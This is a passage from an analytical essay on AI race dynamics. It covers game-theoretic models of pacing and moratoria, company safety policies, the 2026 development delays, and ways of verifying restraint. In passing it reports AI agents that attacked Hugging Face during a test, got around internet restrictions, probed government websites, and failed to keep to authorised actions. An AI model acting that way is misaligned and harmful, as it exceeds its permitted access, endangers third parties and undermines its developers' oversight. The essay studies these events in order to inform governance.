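Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag, as before. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Between the two, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The paper's formula can be used to estimate this limit if the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10%, pacing would survive a lag of nearly five years at a hazard of 3% a year, but only about five months at 2.1%.

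Real lags are also a matter of months, so hidden AI models would wreck cooperation mainly where firms see only a slight advantage in pacing. An outside evaluator with access to internal models would also help most there. Faster news never hurts in this theoretical model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither firm suspects that the other would race no matter what.

### Whether states would stop

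A government may have the authority to order all competing firms to slow down. No one has that authority over governments, so objectors often name China as the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest.

In the paper's model, two states each choose once, to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its system has a 15% chance of escaping control. The paper bases this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures how much the winner's advantage hurts the loser.

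What the states do depends mainly on *C*. The table gives the cutoffs from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Both pausing is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser gets 0.3, and luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

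The paper calls the world below both cutoffs Preemption, where both states race. The world between them is Trust, another stag hunt, and the world above them is Safe Harmony, where both pause. In the table's first row, a mutual pause is stable once a government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably put the ratio far higher.

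If one state is well ahead, a fourth world is possible, which the paper calls Subversion. For example, the leader might have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. Under the assumptions in the first row, with *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it is still likely to win. The follower races, because the pause has given it a better chance of winning. B faces a similar temptation in the invented case.

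The paper describes the factor labeled "luck" in the table as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so more luck only makes the winner harder to predict. The finding that uncertainty makes pausing easier therefore applies to uncertainty about who would win, and doesn't show how doubts about the technology itself would affect a government.

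Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments have come to see the danger as greater since 2023, citing open letters, polls, international summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government would give up a lead because of it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition.

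*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

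When both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that cheating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 12. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below 12 and a stag-hunt coordination game if it is above 12.

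In RAND's model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, however large the harm *c* is, because the full harm occurs as soon as either country accelerates. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's caution matters, so a careful leader who still wins prevents the catastrophe. Someone who says that unilateral restraint is never rational for a state may therefore be assuming that the rival's haste alone causes all the harm.

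Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose *c* is 6, which would make cheating worthwhile in a single round. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, a country that cheats can expect to gain only a tenth of the 12 before its rival notices and accelerates too, but it still brings on the full loss of 6. Neither country cheats if we ignore what they earn along the way. Those earnings can change the result, since AI development is already profitable and a country that accelerates alone may earn more in the meantime. The threat to retaliate also works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

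### Rivals who disagree about the danger

In all these models, both sides agree about how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree, which matters because each side acts on its own estimate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom.

In the pacing model with cutoffs of 2% and 5% a year, both A and B race if A believes the effective hazard is 3% and B believes it is 1%. B thinks it is better off racing even if A paces. A knows this, and at 3% it isn't worried enough to slow down against a rival that always races. A would have paced if B had shared its view.

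RAND's model gives the same result if one country puts *c* at 15 and the other at 8. The less worried country accelerates, and the other follows. For equal states in the first row of the moratorium table, a state with *C* = 5 would join a mutual pause but would race against one with *C* = 1. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that sees much less danger would keep going long after its rival wanted to stop, so to the rival that firm might as well be the type that never stops.

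The less worried side therefore tends to determine how fast both sides go, unless the other side is worried enough to slow down alone. This gives A a practical reason to share evidence of danger with B, even when the evidence is commercially sensitive. B's public statements about risk also bear on the objection only if B's decision-makers believe them.

### More than two developers

Extra rivals make a stag hunt harder if any one of them can ruin the result. In the simple table, A needed a 60% chance that B would stop. If A has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is 66%. With a fifth rival it falls to 59%, so A should race. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional states to shrink the range in which a moratorium is stable. The argument that each firm in turn will stop once its rivals have applies to any number of firms, but only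 if all of them see everything at once and none doubts the others.

Assuming that American companies decide independently is too pessimistic, since one law or public scandal could lead several of them to stop together. Mergers would reduce the number of companies that have to agree. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare, though it would also concentrate power.

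A also doesn't need every rival's cooperation if only the first system matters. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the most advanced firm alone determines the danger, so a distant follower adds none until it catches up with the leader. In the invented case, if A and B both choose the safer design, A finishes in month 6 and C in month 9, so A needs B's cooperation but not C's. But if each system adds its own risk, C's caution matters too, however late C finishes.

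### Leaders who escape the harm

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they ignore a catastrophe that would kill many people but leave them in business. Suppose the effective hazard is 3% a year but only half of the possible disasters would ruin the firm. The firm then acts as if the hazard were 1.5%. That is below the lower cutoff of 2%, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took into account the losses to the rest of society. Making firms legally liable for those losses is one way to achieve this, although no court could collect damages after human extinction.

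Countries have the same problem. In RAND's model, a shared cost of 15 is enough to make cooperation stable, but a government that could shift half of it onto other countries would count only 7.5 of it and accelerate. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility without modelling it. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government is made up of people with their own interests. An American ruling party, for example, faces a presidential election every four years. A leader who expects to leave office soon will discount later dangers more heavily than the country should, and in the pacing model, less patience favours racing.

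No executive or president would escape extinction, so an adviser predicting B's response should ask which catastrophe B's leaders have in mind. If they expect large cyberattacks or lost jobs, which would mostly harm other people, B may race even if it agrees with A about how likely the harm is. If they think their own system could kill them, they have a selfish reason to stop when A does.

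## Slowing down alone

A may never learn whether B would stop, but it can slow down without B's cooperation. A developer that is ahead can *spend its lead*, which means working on safety, instead of getting further ahead, until its rivals catch up.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the invented case, A can delay for three months before B draws level. The full safety programme takes six months, so doing all of it would put A three months behind B unless B slowed down too. A could instead do half the programme and finish just before B. The value of doing half depends on how quickly the work lowers A's risk from 10% towards 2%.

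| How the safety work lowers A's risk | A's risk after 3 months | Total risk if B's system adds its own 15% |
|---|---|---|
| By the same proportion every month | 4.5% | 18.8% |
| By the same number of points every month | 6% | 20.1% |
| Only at the very end | 10% | 23.5% |

If only the first system matters, the middle column is the total risk. Half the programme is then better than hurrying, at 10%, and better than completing the programme, which lets B's 15% system arrive first. This does not hold if the programme's benefit comes only at the end. If each system adds its own risk, A should complete the programme, for a total of 16.7%, because arriving after B does not raise the total.

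A also has to allow for errors in its estimate of the lead. Suppose only the first system matters, A's risk falls evenly, and B is equally likely to finish in month 2, 3 or 4. If A finishes just before month 2, it is certain to be first, with a risk of 7.3%. If it finishes just before month 3, its own risk is 6%, but B has a one in three chance of having finished first, which brings the average risk to 9%. With these numbers, A should plan around the earliest date B could plausibly finish.

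After a three-month delay, A would be level with B and could not delay its next system, which may be more dangerous, without falling behind. That is a reason to save the lead for later. But the lead can shrink in the meantime, and safety methods developed during an early delay may still be useful for later systems.

People disagree most about how much time safety work needs. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will probably take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He thinks a lead of a few months may still give the United States time to negotiate. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei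 opposes a pause but thinks that the right choices, including a slower pace, can make the risks very small.

### Choosing what to slow

A company can hold back the release of a model, its use inside the company, or the training of the next one.

| What the company holds back | What followers can do meanwhile | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Carry on, but without the new model's outputs to learn from | That no product has appeared |
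| Use of the new model in research | Speed up their research with their own models | Nothing, unless the company opens its records |
| Training of the next model | Catch up by repeating the leader's earlier steps | Little, though a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity |

Holding back a release gives followers the least help, but it mainly prevents misuse by customers. It would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests. It also fails if outsiders gain access to the model anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement, according to the software blog Tech Trenches.

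In November 2026 Anthropic announced a limit on internal use aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during the 14 days, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

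The company also has to decide what ends the delay. A fixed date is easy to understand, but the safety work may not be finished by then. A condition avoids that problem but gives a lot of power to whoever judges whether the company has met it. Anthropic combined the two when it moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. A company could answer that objection by writing down the required test results in advance and asking someone outside the project to judge them.

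### What the companies promise if rivals don't hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a version of the objection into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, describes the safeguards that a model needs once it reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in hacking, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself. In a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

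- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a risky system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it.

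OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is true of misuse but much less true of accidents, because a system that escaped from OpenAI would add to the danger from a rival's system. A strict reading of the first condition would therefore rarely allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards against losing control of its own models.

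Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism. The third condition stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other step by step, since neither may go below the other. But it also lets the least careful company with a comparable model set the level that OpenAI has to beat. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

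Critics have paid less attention to another passage, which applies even without confirmed wrongdoing by a rival. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether any model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Many risky models from rivals could therefore affect an ordinary decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had described the 2024 version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debate whether the earlier policy amounted to a promise to pause alone, or whether people had always understood that it had escape clauses.

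Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

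Some of Anthropic's commitments remain unconditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the example of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic promises to keep at their existing level or better whatever its competitors do. But its promises for a "highly capable" model depend on what competitors do. In AI research, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

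| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
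| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the objection is about. Under this policy, A would not have to delay, because B is only three months away and hasn't shown that its system is safe. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the older commitment before any rival had tested it.

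The two policies also put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies usually don't know enough about each other to be sure of either, so OpenAI usually remains bound by its safeguards while Anthropic is free to continue.

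But Anthropic did make the objection harder to use casually. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if the argument that others pose the same risk anyway is a major reason for going ahead. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A could adopt this rule whatever it decides about the safer design, since the people who run a project are the most tempted to excuse it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

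### The delays of 2026

Each company slowed down on its own during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and in August the company announced a pause in some of its training. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) connects the pause to the attack. According to Tech Brew, Altman said that AI safety was "more important than any company's momentum". On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for hacking.

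Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Reports differ about what prompted the pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

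Anthropic's main delays were more precautionary. It held back Mythos because of what people might do with it. It later delayed pretraining to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted this delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

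| What the company held back | Length | Known cost | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, August | 2 weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run | No figure for the pause | Anthropic also suspended some riskier training |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its top models, September | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Unspecified competitive losses | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
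| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The October release | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June | "A significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Amodei | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking skill in April |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November to January | 6 weeks, in a race where American leads are a few months | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
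| Anthropic: research use of each new frontier model | 14 days | 2 to 4 weeks in total, in Lifland's projection | Google credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress |

OpenAI's own account of the September losses is in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The count of Google's models is from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

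OpenAI also accepted a lasting burden when it added new monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20% of computing power. If computing power is the bottleneck, five weeks of work now takes six. Because the overhead is ongoing, it may eventually delay OpenAI more than the two-week pause that drew more attention.

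### What rivals did, and why

Consistent with the objection, rivals mostly carried on when one developer slowed down. In the Mythos case, which fits the objection best, Anthropic withheld a model with dangerous hacking skills, and within three months a competitor had one with similar skills. An earlier case looks similar. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race, and calls the decision "very commercially expensive". The arms race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

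Neither case proves that the restraint was useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the race might have started several months sooner. A few months without general access to Mythos may also have given defenders time to fix weaknesses in their software, though nobody has measured how much harm this prevented.

It is just as hard to show that a delay caused anything a rival did. Google announced its first Gemini 4 model at the end of September, two months before Amodei's essay on the pretraining delay. Companies plan such models long in advance, so Google would probably have released the Gemini 4 models with or without the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic cut back at about the same time in August, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models, so the timing doesn't show that one imitated the other.

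Anthropic's rivals have agreed with it more readily than they have copied its delays. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Tech Trenches points out that their statement had no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

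Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the assumption that restraint requires sacrifice. According to TimesLIVE, he holds that competition and legal liability already give each laboratory enough reason to train its models safely, and that each can act alone. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, the objection largely disappears, because careless companies would suffer the consequences. But liability deters only harms that a court could trace to the company and make it pay for. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient, because "the incentives do not line up".

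Some Chinese reactions fit the objection better. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairperson, said that Chinese developers might not yet be advanced enough to experience the risks that American companies reported, and that they should keep developing more powerful models. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back. These comments came in September, in response to Amodei's call for pacing, so they don't show how Chinese companies reacted to the later delays.

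### How much the delays cost

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial" because American companies are so close together. Lifland's modelling suggests a much smaller effect, with a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

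The two figures measure different things. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the six weeks, and its January training run can use whatever that research finds. The start of the run is therefore delayed much more than the company's overall progress. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that the research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

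Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. In his projection, the wait delays the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He stresses that such projections are highly uncertain. The Straits Times notes that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, and takes the difference as a sign of competitive pressure on Anthropic.

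If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the objection has little force against the pretraining delay, because rivals gain almost nothing from it. But a company's willingness to accept such a small loss is weak evidence that it could withstand the six-month delay that A's safer design would require. Most of the benefit of the pretraining delay has to come from how Anthropic uses the time. Constantin reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others following. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

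Withholding Mythos cost more, but it did not ruin Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was still withholding the model, OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion. Tech Brew describes Anthropic as earning more than OpenAI that quarter, a reversal from 2025, and attributes Anthropic's growth to its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic might have earned even more by releasing Mythos earlier. Still, a company with other popular products can evidently withhold its best model for several months and keep growing.

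Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei disclosed the pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company was joining the MSCI share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares, and Tech Trenches says this makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

### Whether anyone can check

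Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. This is Tech Trenches' main criticism, and it objects to the 14-day wait on the same grounds. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check or publish a record of how researchers use a new model.

Tech Trenches also complains that products kept shipping. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for pacing, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* made a similar complaint about both companies in June. Amodei has argued for slower progress and rejected a halt, so these releases don't contradict what Anthropic promised. But they show that the pretraining delay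 did not interrupt sales, and that outsiders can't infer a slowdown in research from the products on offer.

The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, as quoted by Tech Trenches, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", to protect its weights from theft. It listed this among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing also came before the November essay, which makes it less likely that the company invented the delay for the essay. But the dates come from Anthropic, and investors had no way to confirm them.

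Amodei partly agrees with his critics. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Anthropic has let in outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so it left before the month when pretraining had been due to start. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In thezvi's view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

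A could make its delay more believable by giving an evaluator the planned training date before announcing a change. The evaluator could then check the computing records to see what A's chips were doing during the delay, without publishing A's technical secrets. Such checks would matter little if A only wanted time for safety work. But if A hopes that B will slow down in response, B needs some reason to believe that A has slowed down.

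## Making restraint depend on others

With a conditional commitment, a developer promises to slow down or stop if named competitors verifiably do the same. This answers the objection directly, because if a rival refuses, the developer also presses ahead and so sacrifices nothing.

In the invented case, suppose A offers to build its safer design if B does too, and B accepts with probability *p*. If only the first system matters, the risk is 2% when B accepts and 10% when B refuses, because A then releases its ordinary system. The average risk is 10 − 8*p* per cent, which is never higher than the 10% risk from hurrying. When A slowed down alone, the average risk was 15 − 13*p* per cent, so A needed at least a 38% chance that B would follow to do no worse than by hurrying.

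The offer also changes what B can gain by cheating. If B is sure that A will wait, it may hurry because it can then win. But if A keeps its ordinary system ready and discovers the cheating before month 3, when B's system would be finished, A still finishes first. B has then only lowered the chance that A's system is safe from 98% to 90%, which is worse for B unless it thinks a safe win for A is as bad as a catastrophe. A's inspectors therefore have only as long as A's lead over B to discover the cheating.

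If each system instead adds its own risk, A should build the safer design even if B refuses, because doing so lowers the total risk from 23.5% to 16.7%. A promise to match B's haste would commit A to the worse option. So a developer should attach conditions only to measures that are useless or harmful unless other developers adopt them too, and adopt the rest unconditionally.

### What the promise has to specify

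In *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme published by GovAI, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the others pause related work when they hear about it. They resume once the safeguards are good enough. The scheme has four versions, based on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a law.

Any such promise has to say who must join. If it depends on every competitor, each of them has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States, China and India are among those that never have. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals needed ratification by only eleven states with two thirds of the world's consumption, and its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI developers could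 promise to slow down once everyone close enough to overtake them has joined. If only the first system built matters, A needs B to join but not C, because C can't finish before A does, even if A takes the time to build a safer system.

The parties also have to choose what to limit. Outsiders can easily see a halt to product releases, but it allows research inside the company to continue. A cap on computing power is harder to check and doesn't limit gains from better algorithms. A cap on capability would address the danger most directly, but the developers would have to agree on how to measure it.

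If a pause begins when a model fails a test, the developer has a reason to skip the test or choose an easy one. A shared auditor helps prevent this. So does the rule that everyone pauses together, because a company has less reason to hide a failure if its rivals must stop too.

If any breach of an agreement lets everyone race, a small violation can destroy the agreement, but if breaches have no consequences, nothing deters cheating. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 took a middle course by limiting the guns of new battleships to 14 inches but allowing 16 if any party to an earlier naval treaty stayed out. Japan stayed out, and the limit rose to 16 inches instead of disappearing. An agreement among AI developers could similarly let each party exceed a limit only as far as the cheater had.

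Finally, the parties need to agree on when the promise ends. A fixed date encourages everyone to stockpile chips and prepare to speed up once it passes. If the end depends on safety results, an independent judge has to assess them, just as when one company delays alone. Carlsmith also warns about "overhangs", in which progress builds up during the restraint and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it. Raising the limits in small steps would make that less likely.

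### What developers have offered

OpenAI's 2018 charter made an early promise of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. A company that considers itself the most careful never has to act on such a promise. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's own leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI. Its closest rivals were a few months away, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

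In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, it wanted a way to confirm that rivals around the world had really slowed, so that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blogger recalls dismissing this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair as long as the promise depends on every rival, and "expects" is weaker than "will". But the statement committed Anthropic to a public position that others can test by offering to slow down.

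The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. They therefore accepted the objection to unilateral restraint and asked for help making conditional restraint possible.

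Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, divided the task into three steps in September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

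Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. An unconditional promise is sensible here because rivals can't trust a later deal unless somebody can check compliance. Amodei added in November that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Those restrictions lengthen the American lead, which makes a delay easier, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to hold China back.

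On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this to an essay that Pachocki published eight days earlier.

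To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity is precise but hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides that text into pieces. Two companies could therefore agree on a limit and still disagree about whether one of them had crossed it. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from letting a finished model reason for longer.

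OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A conditional commitment would supply that information, but only if each company says in advance how it would respond to what it learns. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might not join it, and thezvi suggests asking him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. An adviser can ask the same of anyone who cites a rival as the reason for racing, because a no would show that the rival isn't the real reason.

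### What inspectors can check

Advanced chips are the best starting point, because a few companies make them and frontier projects need them in large numbers. Governments could register each chip at the factory and track its owner. Amodei supports three bills on chips, according to thezvi. One of them, the Chip Security Act, was drafted to require a way to confirm where exported chips are.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip from 2023, need roughly 140 megawatts with their servers and cooling, and satellite images show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But the images don't show what the chips are computing, so a company could train a forbidden model in the same building it uses to answer customers' questions.

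Inspectors need the developer's cooperation to check a training run. The developer can save the training data and periodic copies of the model, and the inspectors can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they get the same result. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme like this in 2023. Inspectors can also examine what a random sample of chips has been used for. If a company has diverted 10% of its chips, a sample of 30 has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all of them. If it has diverted only 1%, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. Both methods work only for chips that the inspectors know about.

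Embedded evaluators can see things that no satellite or chip log would show, such as a change in a project's purpose. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He favors them because, when Anthropic writes its own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators may also be able to measure how quickly a company's models are improving. According to The Straits Times, METR worked inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But a company can deceive its evaluators by keeping them away from the relevant team, and a state can run a project they have never heard of.

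Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to check, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. It also erodes limits on computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much effective training after two years, so the parties would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict research too. Inspectors could look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, but neither would reliably catch a small secret team.

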